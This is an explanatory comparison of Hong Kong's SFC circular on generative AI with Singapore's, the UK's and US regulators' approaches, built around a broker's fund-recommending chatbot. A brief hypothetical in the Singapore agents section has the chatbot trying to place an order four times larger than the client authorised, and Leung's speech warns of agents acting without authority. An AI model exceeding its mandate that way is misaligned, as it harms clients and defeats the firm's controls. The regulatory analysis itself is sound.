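# Hong Kong's SFC circular on generative AI compared with other financial regulators' AI rules

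## What does the Hong Kong circular require, and of whom?

On 12 November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) sent the firms it licenses a circular on generative AI language models, effective the same day. It covers how those firms should choose, test, supervise and disclose the models they use in regulated business. Singapore addressed the technology through guidelines in 2026, the European Union through a general AI statute, and the United Kingdom and the United States mostly through rules that predate it. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, publishes reports for all of them.

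Mondaq's *Guide to SFC Enforcement Action* describes the SFC as the primary regulator of Hong Kong's securities and futures market. A company needs an SFC licence to deal in securities, advise on them or manage assets for others. Companies with a licence are called licensed corporations, and typical examples are brokers, asset managers, hedge funds and private equity firms. Banks answer mainly to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA).

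A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible answer to whatever the user types, which is called a prompt. Sometimes the answer is fluent and confident but factually wrong, which is called a hallucination. A retail client who reads the wrong fee or risk rating for a fund has no easy way to notice the error, and may have bought the fund before anyone does.

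This comparison uses one test case throughout. A broker's app includes a chatbot that runs on a language model the broker rents from a technology company. A retail client describes some savings and asks for something safer than shares, and the chatbot recommends a fund.

### What happens to a firm that ignores a circular?

The circular, which is not legislation, is meant to guide firms on obligations they already have, according to *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance. Many of those obligations are in the SFC's *Code of Conduct* (2024). Paragraph 5.2 sets out the duty of suitability, under which a firm that recommends an investment should make sure the recommendation is reasonable for that client, given what the firm knows or ought to know about the client. The October 2024 edition of the code was current when the circular came out, but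 the SFC's *Codes* page lists a newer version, dated 2 January 2026.

The Code is itself soft law. Its explanatory notes state that it "does not have the force of law", and under paragraph 1.4 a breach alone does not expose a firm to proceedings. But a court must take the Code into account where relevant, and the SFC must consider whether the breach reflects badly on the firm's fitness to hold a licence.

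The pressure to comply comes from the SFC's power over firms' licences. Under section 194 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the SFC may discipline a firm that is guilty of misconduct or that it no longer thinks "fit and proper". *The Administration's Response to Issues Raised at the Subcommittee Meeting* (2011), a Hong Kong government paper for legislators, sets out the statutory definition of misconduct. The definition ends with a very broad category: any act or omission in a regulated activity that, in the SFC's opinion, is, or is likely to be, prejudicial to the investing public or the public interest. The SFC must consider its published codes and guidelines before it forms that opinion. When it decides whether to act and how severely, it also considers whether it has issued guidance on the conduct in question. The SFC issued its circular on generative AI in November 2024, so a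 broker whose chatbot misleads clients will struggle to argue that it had no warning.

The SFC can suspend or revoke a firm's licence and reprimand the firm publicly. It can also fine the firm up to HK$10 million or three times the profit gained or loss avoided, whichever is higher. A firm can challenge a sanction before the Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal, chaired by a High Court judge. The tribunal can review the merits afresh, and the firm can appeal its decision to the Court of Appeal.

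It is less certain how much weight that tribunal would give a circular. The Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh recounts a 2009 case in which the SFC had disciplined a foreign exchange group for passing trades to an unlicensed affiliate in New Zealand. The tribunal upheld the discipline but dismissed the FAQs on the SFC's website that dealt with the point at issue. The tribunal interprets the law for itself, although a circular addressed to every licensed corporation presumably carries more weight than FAQs.

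### Scope and the four principles

The circular applies whenever a licensed corporation uses a language model, or a product containing one, in its regulated activities. According to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, it applies whether the firm built the model, got it from a group company, rented it from a supplier or downloaded it from an open platform. The broker in the test case is therefore covered, although it has never trained a model. The SFC wants firms to take measures in proportion to the harm that each particular use could cause.

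The first of the circular's four core principles requires senior management to ensure that the firm has effective policies, controls and oversight by qualified staff throughout the model's life, from design to retirement. These staff must come from the business, risk, compliance and technology functions and between them understand AI, data science, model risk and the products on sale. A firm may delegate some of the work, such as validation, to a group company, but it remains responsible for the result.

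The second principle, model risk management, is the most technical, and Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) gives the fullest account of it. A firm must validate a model by testing it before approval and again after any material change. The tests must cover the whole system, from the user's input to the final output, including every filter and document search in between. Where practicable, the people who validate and approve the model should not be its developers. Monitoring continues after launch because performance can drift, and the SFC singles out changes in market conditions and new training datasets as reasons to review the model. The SFC also warns that some vendors market products as eliminating hallucination, and says firms should check how reliable these products are.

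The third principle covers cybersecurity and data. Firms should periodically attack their own models to find weaknesses, encrypt non-public data, and keep sensitive information out of prompts. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* adds that firms need a way to spot intrusions quickly and, where appropriate, suspend the model.

The fourth covers suppliers. A firm must investigate a provider before signing and monitor it afterwards. It must assess how much harm it would suffer if the provider broke privacy or copyright law or went offline, and it needs a contingency plan. If a supplier discloses little about its model, as is often the case, the firm should find out, as far as practicable, whether the supplier has a sound risk framework, and then test whether the output suits the intended use. If the model is open-source and has no identifiable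 supplier, the firm must still meet the other applicable requirements itself.

The development duties, including the separation of staff, apply only to firms that develop a model. Clifford Chance reports that the SFC defines "development" broadly, to include fine-tuning (further training on the firm's own data), retrieval-augmented generation (having the model look up documents before it answers), content filtering and connecting outside tools. A firm that only sets the essential parameters of an off-the-shelf product does not have these duties, but it must still validate, approve and monitor the product.

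In the SFC's terms, the broker is a developer, though it probably thinks of itself as a customer who bought a chatbot. To recommend funds, the chatbot needs to know which ones the broker sells, and the normal way to arrange that is to connect it to the fund documents. This is retrieval-augmented generation, which the SFC counts as development.

### The extra duties for high-risk uses

The SFC generally treats a use as high-risk if the model provides investment recommendations, advice or research to clients or investors. The test case clearly fits this description. Other uses can also be high-risk. According to Clifford Chance, the SFC's reason is that bad output could misinform clients or lead to a recommendation of unsuitable products. The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, for types of system that the Act lists.

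The extra duties begin at the planning stage, before there is anything to test. The circular refers firms planning a high-risk use to the Information Rules, separate statutory rules that require them to notify the SFC of significant changes in their business and services. The SFC also encourages firms to discuss their plans with it at this stage. Formally, firms need only notify the SFC, though a broker would be unwise to proceed if the SFC expressed doubts.

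The broker must next validate the chatbot's factual accuracy. It might ask the chatbot several hundred questions with known answers, on fees, risk ratings, minimum investments and who may buy each product, and count the errors. The SFC requires accuracy "commensurate with the specific use case" but doesn't set a number, so the broker has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

The broker must also test reworded versions of its questions. Language models can give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing, and the SFC wants firms to check for this. Suppose one client asks for "something safer than shares" and another, with the same savings and aims, asks for "a low-risk fund". If the model recommends a money market fund to the first and high-yield bonds to the second, checking the individual facts in each answer would not reveal the problem.

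Once the chatbot is live, the firm must tell the client at every interaction, not just when the account is opened, that an AI is answering and that the answer may be inaccurate. The firm must also keep testing and monitoring the chatbot, even if a person checks its output.

For high-risk uses, the SFC requires a human in the loop to review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. This requirement does not cover suitability. An accurate recommendation can still be unsuitable for a client who needs the money in six months. The duty to ensure suitability comes from paragraph 5.2 of the Code, so a reviewer who checks only the facts satisfies the circular but may leave the broker in breach of this older and more important duty.

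Firms remain accountable for AI output whatever safeguards they have adopted, even if the supplier is at fault. MinterEllison, in *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*, reads the circular as placing the fault for wrong information on the firm that failed to verify it. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, had already said that the SFC would pursue the licensed firm, "not the AI", for conduct breaches, as Castagnone reported in *Hong Kong finance sector on the hook to deploy AI responsibly*. The firm can try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, and Linklaters recommends seeking indemnities where appropriate.

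### Can a chatbot that answers at once have a human in the loop?

Taken literally, no. If a person has to read the recommendation before the client does, the client waits.

Clifford Chance notes that the SFC may be flexible about human review depending on the use, and A&O Shearman describes the flexibility as case by case. A&O Shearman gives communications surveillance, in which software scans messages for signs of misconduct, as an example of a use where blanket review may be impractical. No client is waiting to act on that output. A chatbot that tells retail clients what to buy is close to the opposite case, and the SFC seems unlikely to waive its main safeguard for a use it defines as high risk. A broker that wants an exception should ask for one early and not count on getting it.

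The broker could instead hold each recommendation in a queue until a qualified adviser approves it. This plainly complies, but the cost rises with every conversation, and an adviser who clears two hundred drafts a day may stop reading them properly. Alternatively, the chatbot could answer questions about passwords and settlement dates immediately, but hand over to a person when the conversation turns to what to buy. That is probably the most practical design. Its weak point is the handover, because a client who asks which funds are low-risk and gets three names back has received something very like a recommendation.

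A firm could instead have staff write and approve a set of recommendations in advance and let the model pick one. The facts would then be right, but no one would review the match between client and fund, which suitability depends on. An even cheaper option is to let the chatbot answer freely while supervisors watch a sample of conversations and step in when something looks wrong. This approach, known as a human *on* the loop, catches errors only after the client has read them.

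### Objections

The most common complaint is cost. Debevoise expects some firms to need significantly larger compliance budgets, and Linklaters also foresees added expense. DigiconAsia attributes the burden to training and monitoring, safeguards for high-risk uses, validation, and checks on suppliers. None of the three gives a figure. The burden seems likely to be greatest for small brokers, because some employ too few people to separate developers from validators.

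The SFC has given firms some leeway. The duties scale with risk, and several apply only "where practicable". The SFC acknowledged that firms may need time to update their policies and promised a pragmatic approach to compliance, although it gave no formal grace period. According to DigiconAsia, it also seems to have softened its language on validation after industry feedback, and now asks for "adequate validation". This change may be smaller than it sounds, because firms must still validate before use, after significant changes and throughout the model's life.

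The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the line between internal and client-facing uses is unclear in practice, as DigiconAsia points out. An analyst might have a model summarise a 200-page prospectus and then write a recommendation from the summary. It is unclear whether the model has then provided research to a client. The analyst could count as the human in the loop, but if the analyst never opens the prospectus, a hallucinated figure reaches the client under the analyst's name. DigiconAsia advises firms in doubt to prepare to apply the stricter safeguards to all uses, which strengthens the first objection.

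Under the circular, according to Debevoise, firms should identify high-risk uses by considering the possible harm to clients if the output is wrong. By that test, a prospectus summary looks high-risk and a summary of the firm's travel policy does not. The principle is sensible, but a compliance officer who wants to know in advance whether a tool counts as high-risk will still have to ask the SFC.

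### What the SFC has done since

In March 2026 Hong Kong's financial regulators set up a joint testing scheme, the GenA.I. Sandbox++. According to the city's pensions regulator, the MPFA (2026), the scheme aims to help participants develop and pilot AI products and to give them early feedback from supervisors. It focuses mainly on risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience; a chatbot that recommends funds would presumably have to enter under customer experience. Cheng (2026) reported in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* that the first cohort followed in August, with 36 use cases from 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. In *SFC, HKMA launch first cohort of AI sandbox focused on agents*, Srinivasan (2026) interpreted the selection as a shift towards agentic AI, meaning systems that use data and tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal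 with limited human instruction.

Between those dates, on 2 June 2026, the SFC issued a circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Cybersecurity incidents had risen 27% in a year, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*, and the SFC urged firms to review their defences. The new circular also covers the risks from AI that firms run themselves, such as the broker's chatbot, which an attacker could use to get in. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that firms should manage those risks consistently with the 2024 circular and comply with the same notification rules for high-risk uses.

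The SFC then carried out its first survey of AI adoption and published the results on 2 November 2026. *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), an article in the mainland newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), summarises them. The survey ran in July and August and covered 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. Of the institutions, 30% already used agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were piloting it. The survey also found that 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems and 95% expected to speed up their deployment of AI over the next twelve months.

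These percentages come from a small sample. If the base is the 20 institutions, all of them large, 30% is six firms. 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* that a wider study by the research arm of Hong Kong's Academy of Finance found only 13% of financial institutions using agentic AI, with 56% planning to. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but the SFC's figures are best read as describing large firms. Those firms used agents mainly to retrieve data, draft content, write software and run operational workflows, along with some trading-related work, and advising retail clients was not among the main uses.

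On the day the survey came out, Leung told Hong Kong's FinTech Week that it is impractical for people to review every intermediate step an AI agent takes. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarises the speech in *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). She announced principles-based guidance for more autonomous uses, which will set the standard and leave the method to the firm. It will draw on the survey and the sandbox trials, and focus on human accountability and oversight across the whole workflow. She is concerned that an agent can compound an error from one step to the next, act without authority, or accidentally disrupt other institutions. Firms might therefore begin by giving agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work such as back-office processes. Advice to clients, portfolio decisions and trading will need stricter safeguards, in proportion to the risk.

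This appears consistent with the 2024 rule, which requires a person to review the output before the user gets it but has never required anyone to inspect each step along the way. Leung's suggestion of more freedom does not extend to client advice. According to Linklaters' account of the circular, the SFC had already cautioned against relying too heavily on language models in agentic workflows, because it is hard to build enough human supervision into them.

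The speech shows how little a check at the end can catch. Suppose the broker upgrades its chatbot to fetch the client's profile, work out a risk score, search the fund list, compare charges and draft a reply. A reviewer who sees only the reply can confirm that the fund exists and that the fee is right. But if the agent misread the client's age at the start, the later steps will be wrong and the reply will still look fine. Oversight of the whole workflow would mean earlier controls, such as limits on the data and actions open to the agent, logs that the reviewer can open, and automatic stops when a score looks odd. It is unclear whether the SFC will add such controls to the human review of advice or accept them as a replacement for it. Leung's remarks on client advice suggest it will add them.

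The SFC does not appear to have issued the guidance by early December 2026. In late November, *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) covered a paper on agentic AI, but that paper came from the HKMA and concerns banks. For now, the broker's chatbot remains under the 2024 circular, and someone has to read the chatbot's recommendations before the client sees them.

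## How does Singapore's approach differ from Hong Kong's?

In Hong Kong, a bank that launches an AI adviser answers mainly to the HKMA, while a broker that launches the same product answers to the SFC. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank, oversees banks, insurers, securities firms and payment companies. On 7 October 2026, it issued a single set of AI guidelines for all of them.

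The biggest difference for the broker in the test case is that in Singapore it assesses the chatbot's risk itself, while the SFC has already decided that recommending investments to clients is generally high-risk. In Singapore, the amount of human review depends on the broker's assessment.

The MAS guidelines also cover more technology. If the broker replaced its language model with an older kind of statistical model that scores funds against a client's answers to a questionnaire, the SFC's circular would no longer apply, although the duty of suitability still would. The MAS guidelines would apply to both versions.

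### The FEAT principles

MAS started with 14 voluntary principles, published in November 2018, on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). They cover AI and data analytics that assist or replace human decision-making.

Four of the principles deal with fairness. A firm should not systematically disadvantage any person or group through AI-driven decisions unless it can justify doing so, and it should regularly check its data and models for accuracy and unintentional bias. Two deal with ethics, and the more concrete one holds AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones. Five deal with accountability. One makes firms accountable for models they buy as well as those they build, and another gives customers a way to query a decision and ask for a review.

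The last three principles, on transparency, are less strict than Hong Kong's rules. A firm should tell customers in its general communications that it uses AI, and should explain on request what data it used and how the data affected the decision. A paragraph on a broker's website would arguably be enough to disclose the use of AI, whereas the SFC requires a warning every time a client uses the chatbot.

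FEAT leaves most of the difficult decisions to firms. For example, a broker's chatbot might recommend bonds to older clients more often than to younger ones, which could be sensible or unfair. FEAT allows this if the broker can justify it, but it doesn't include a measure of fairness or set a limit on differences between groups. From 2019 MAS ran an industry project, Veritas, to develop such measures. FEAT also predates chatbots built on language models, so it offers little guidance on hallucination.

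### Project MindForge

MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to strengthen AI risk management in financial firms, according to a MAS release carried by the markets news service Mondo Visione. In the first phase, a group of banks and technology companies worked with MAS on a risk framework for generative AI. The framework has seven parts: accountability and governance, monitoring and stability, transparency and explainability, fairness and bias, legal and regulatory risk, ethics and impact, and cyber and data security. Four of these correspond to the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). The other three cover stability, law and security, which are roughly the areas where language models cause problems that older models did not.

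MAS then reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published the good practices it had seen, including some for generative and third-party AI, according to Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025). For AI that a bank buys in, MAS's paper mentions extra testing by the bank, contingency plans, and contracts that require suppliers to tell the bank when they add AI to a product. Without such a contract, a broker could buy ordinary customer service software and might not know that a later update had enabled it to answer questions about funds.

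MindForge's second phase produced a toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026. The consortium behind it has 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital market firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Its main part is a handbook on putting a risk framework into practice. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* reports that the handbook's four sections follow the draft guidelines and that the participating firms contributed case studies. On 24 March, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking.

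The SFC published no comparable toolkit with its circular, though one would presumably help a compliance officer who has never built an inventory of AI systems. But the toolkit came out while MAS was still reviewing feedback on its draft guidelines, so a firm that copied it in March needs to check its work against the final version. The firms that could spare staff for the consortium are also probably not small brokers, so a small broker may have to simplify their methods a lot.

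### What the guidelines require

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four key expectations. Firms should strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountability, identify and manage those risks throughout the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

In Singapore, the board and senior management should set the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take) and its management framework, policies and procedures, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). The SFC's circular places the equivalent responsibility on senior management.

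The next step is to identify where the firm uses AI and rate each use. Under the draft that MAS published in November 2025, a firm assesses each use on its impact, its complexity, and how much the firm relies on it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The firm then applies controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the rating. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes baseline policies, expected of every firm, from further measures for firms that have integrated AI into their business. A brokerage whose staff use AI only to tidy up emails would need just the baseline policies, while the broker with the chatbot would also need the further measures.

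Life cycle controls run from data and testing to monitoring and retirement. For high-risk AI, the draft calls for independent validation before launch, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. Firms should also monitor the running system, be able to switch it off, and validate it again after significant changes. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes that firms should be able to explain more as the risk rating rises. It also describes the guidelines as a complement to FEAT, so the 2018 principles remain in place.

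Hong Kong's SFC expects most of the same controls as Singapore, including validation, monitoring, and a way to suspend a model that malfunctions. The two regulators differ mainly on who decides when a firm needs the strictest controls.

Singapore and Hong Kong hardly differ on AI suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A broker in either city remains answerable to its regulator for a bad recommendation, even if a technology company supplied the AI.

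Firms may phase the guidelines in. Tan gives the dates by section number, and Digital Policy Alert matches them to subjects:

| Sections | Subject | Date | What the broker should have by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems | From 7 October 2027 | Senior people who answer for the chatbot, and a risk rating for it |
| 5 and 6 | Life cycle controls and capability | By 7 October 2028 | Testing, human oversight and monitoring that fit the rating, and staff able to carry them out |

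This order makes sense because a firm can't match controls to a rating it hasn't made. But a broker could rate its chatbot high-risk in October 2027 and still have a year before MAS expects the matching controls. The SFC's circular, by contrast, took effect the day it was issued.

### How much weight do MAS guidelines carry?

Guidelines are among MAS's softer instruments. MAS says that breaching one is not a criminal offence and attracts no civil penalty, but that how well a firm observes guidelines may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. A firm that MAS considers risky can expect more attention. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* advises firms to expect supervisors to examine their inventories of AI systems and the ratings they have given those systems.

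Singapore's guidelines have about the same legal status as the SFC's circular. Neither is law, but a supervisor can take supervisory action against a firm that ignores either. Hong Kong's misconduct rules link the SFC's guidance more clearly to disciplinary action.

In Hong Kong, the duty to give suitable advice comes from the SFC's Code of Conduct, which is soft law. In Singapore, the Financial Advisers Act requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for recommending an investment product to a client who may reasonably be expected to rely on the recommendation. That requirement already applies, whatever the timetable for the AI guidelines. A broker that launches the chatbot in Singapore this month has almost two years to complete its AI controls, but must meet the suitability requirement from launch.

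### What changed after the consultation

MAS consulted on the draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The clearest change in the final version is the timetable. MAS originally proposed a 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*. The final version keeps the 12 months for oversight and risk management systems but gives firms 24 months for life cycle controls and capability.

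The extra year covers the more expensive work of independently validating each important AI system and hiring people who can do it. Writing a policy and listing the firm's AI systems is mostly paperwork, but thousands of firms validating their systems at once would be looking for the same specialists.

MAS also gave third-party AI more prominence. The draft had four areas: oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capability. In October, MAS presented third-party AI as a separate key expectation. This may be only a change of emphasis, but it is sensible because most brokers will use other companies' models.

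MAS kept its basic approach, and said respondents had expressed "strong support" for guidelines that rest on principles and scale with risk. ASIFMA (2026), the association for Asia's securities industry, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible adoption while protecting consumers, financial stability and market integrity. This support is unsurprising, since firms had little reason to object to that aim or to an approach that lets them rate their own systems. They are more likely to worry about uncertainty. A firm can tell whether it has complied with a fixed list, however rigid, but a firm that rates its own chatbot doesn't learn whether MAS agrees until supervisors inspect it.

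### Would the chatbot need a human reviewer in Singapore?

The broker would have to rate the chatbot first. Its impact is high because retail clients could put their savings into the wrong fund, and its complexity is high because nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at an answer. Reliance is almost complete if the chatbot sends recommendations straight to clients, but much lower if an adviser approves each one.

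A broker might give the chatbot a moderate risk rating because an adviser reviews every recommendation, and then conclude from that rating that the adviser doesn't need to review every recommendation. The broker can avoid this circular reasoning by rating the chatbot as it would be without the reviewer, and then deciding what the rating requires. On that basis, a chatbot that tells retail clients what to buy would almost certainly be high-risk.

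A high rating would call for independent validation, close monitoring, a way to switch the chatbot off, and strong human oversight. The draft makes oversight proportionate and does not set one form for every chatbot that recommends funds, so the broker could try to justify something lighter than human review of each answer before the client sees it. The broker might limit the chatbot to a short list of simple, diversified funds, have it refuse to advise clients who say they will need the money soon, and have supervisors check a large sample of conversations the same day. This design might pass in Singapore, but in Hong Kong it would fail without special permission from the SFC.

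In its 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services, MAS accepted tools that advise clients with little or no human involvement, often called robo-advisers. It expects firms to test the tools' algorithms and to suspend the advice if they find an error. A typical robo-adviser asks fixed questions and picks from a handful of portfolios by fixed rules, so a firm can test a large share of the possible outcomes in advance. A firm cannot do that for a chatbot that accepts any question and composes a new answer each time, so the precedent only partly supports the broker's case.

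Under Singapore's approach, a broker has a reason to rate its own product leniently, since a lower risk rating means lower costs and a faster launch. Two brokers could rent the same model, sell the same funds and arrive at different ratings. MAS can correct this when it inspects them, but by then clients may have acted on the advice. The SFC's fixed category avoids this problem, but a Hong Kong broker with an excellent chatbot has to pay for the same human review as a broker with a mediocre one. For retail advice, the SFC's rule seems safer while firms have so little experience with these systems. But MAS's rules also have to work for large banks, which have hundreds of less sensitive uses for which a fixed list would quickly become unmanageable.

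### AI agents

MAS's guidelines already cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, so they would apply to an agent that recommends funds. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance would be useful. The SFC has promised its own guidance on more autonomous AI.

MAS is ahead of the SFC on technical safeguards for AI agents. In July 2026 it published a white paper with financial institutions and fintech companies called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which Xinhua summarises in *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Because agents increasingly act too fast for people to supervise them in practice, the paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record what an agent intends to do before it acts. These keep the agent within a mandate and risk limits that the firm has already set. Firms have tried the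 framework in payments, treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and advisory services. It is an industry proposal that firms have no duty to adopt.

Suppose the broker lets its chatbot place orders as well as recommend funds. The client has authorised purchases of up to S$5,000 a month in low-risk funds, but the chatbot tries to buy S$20,000 of a technology fund. A checkpoint would compare the order with the client's authorisation, block the order, and keep a record. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't need a person to monitor it.

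In November 2026 Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, urged banks and wealth managers to limit what AI agents may do with clients' money. He asked why a firm would give an agent looser boundaries than it gives an experienced portfolio manager (Tan Nai Lun, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). Alvin Tan, a minister of state, said separately that Singapore wanted guardrails in finance but they must be proportionate to risk. The following day MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside preventing financial crime and financing smaller businesses (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

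Menon's comparison works well for orders. A portfolio manager has a mandate with limits, and software can check an agent against the same limits. Advice is harder to check this way. If the chatbot recommends a low-risk fund that is on the approved list and under the spending limit, the recommendation will pass every checkpoint, even if the fund takes six months to pay out and the client said three messages earlier that the money is for a house deposit due in March.

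## Why do the United Kingdom and the United States rely on existing rules?

Neither country has an equivalent of the SFC's circular. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, decided that its general rules were enough and has kept to that decision despite pressure from Parliament. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for this kind of technology in 2023 but withdrew it in 2025, leaving the older rules in place.

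### Why the FCA has no AI rulebook

The FCA does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. It argues that flexible principles suit a fast-moving technology better than detailed rules, and that its existing frameworks already mitigate many of the risks. It also believes this approach best supports British growth and competitiveness. That reason has little to do with protecting clients, but supporting growth and competitiveness has been a statutory secondary objective of the FCA since 2023.

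The rules the UK's FCA relies on carry more legal weight than the guidance in Hong Kong or Singapore. The Consumer Duty has been a binding part of the FCA's rulebook since July 2023, and the FCA can fine firms that breach it. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must design products that meet customers' needs and offer fair value, communicate in a way customers can understand, and provide proper support. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* also lists the obligation to act in good faith, which means dealing with customers honestly, fairly and openly.

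The Duty can catch problems that a check for factual errors would miss. Suppose the chatbot recommends a bond fund, quotes the right fee, and explains the danger of rising interest rates in terms that only a bond trader would follow. Every statement is accurate, but the client hasn't understood the risk. The broker also has to monitor what happens to clients, so it should notice if those who used the chatbot end up in more expensive funds than those who spoke to an adviser.

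The other main framework is the senior managers regime, under which named individuals answer for each area of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can take action against the manager of that area for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could avoid blame by saying that the colleagues in charge of IT and risk were responsible. The broker's head of retail business would therefore have to take an interest in the chatbot.

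What counts as reasonable steps is uncertain, and Addleshaw Goddard considers this the central issue. A manager who asked for the chatbot's error rate, read the complaints and delayed the launch until the results improved would presumably be safe, but one who relied on the supplier's brochure would not. Most managers' conduct will fall somewhere between these two examples.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps some firms test AI before and during its use with real customers. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and computing power for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. These firms work with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. According to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*, the uses under test included financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, so Live Testing could suit the broker's chatbot.

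Applications for the first cohort ran from July to September 2025, and applications for the second opened in January 2026. The FCA planned to take about five to ten firms in each cohort, or about 20 in total at most, and promised an evaluation report at the end of the roughly 12-month process. The FCA can learn a good deal from these firms, but most brokers will have to rely on what it publishes.

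### "Wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, which the committee believed exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the existing rules apply to AI, but not for an AI rulebook. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would put them under the financial regulators' direct oversight.

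The replies came out on 16 April. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that all three bodies rejected the “wait and see” description, the Bank of England most explicitly. The FCA repeated that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already cover AI, and pointed to its supervision, sandboxes and live testing. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026.

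The FCA had a fair point, since a regulator that runs live tests is not simply waiting. But its reply did not fully answer the committee's complaint that firms could not tell what the rules required. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms welcomed the absence of AI rules but found it hard to apply existing rules to new situations.

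### The Mills Review and what followed

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) appeared in July and drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. It concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted clarity about how to apply the framework, and no firm argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable.

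Mills describes five stages of AI autonomy, according to what is left for the human to do. People first use AI as a tool, then plan and act alongside it. In the third stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, but the human decides. In the fourth, it prepares actions for a human to approve, and in the fifth, it acts continuously within agreed limits while a human watches the results. Mills finds that the Consumer Duty applies straightforwardly up to the third stage. Beyond that, a firm will struggle to show that the client understood thousands of small decisions, or that consent given once is still meaningful.

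The broker's chatbot recommends a fund and leaves the decision to the client. Because a human decides, the chatbot falls within the part of the scale that Mills finds manageable. However, the SFC wants someone at the firm to check the answer first, and a retail client is badly placed to check it.

Mills is more worried about chatbots that no financial regulator supervises. Only 9% of British consumers take traditional financial advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for it. Few of them realise that they won't have the formal routes to redress. A client of the broker can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who follows the same bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot probably can't. Regulated firms also complain that the rules stop them from offering help as personal as that from unregulated tools. Strict rules for the broker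 could therefore push clients towards a chatbot with fewer protections.

The Mills Review makes seven recommendations, the first of which is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't. The others include monitoring the shift to autonomous models, expanding the FCA's testing schemes and building AI tools for supervision. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, or by about January 2027. The FCA can only recommend a change, because the Treasury defines the perimeter.

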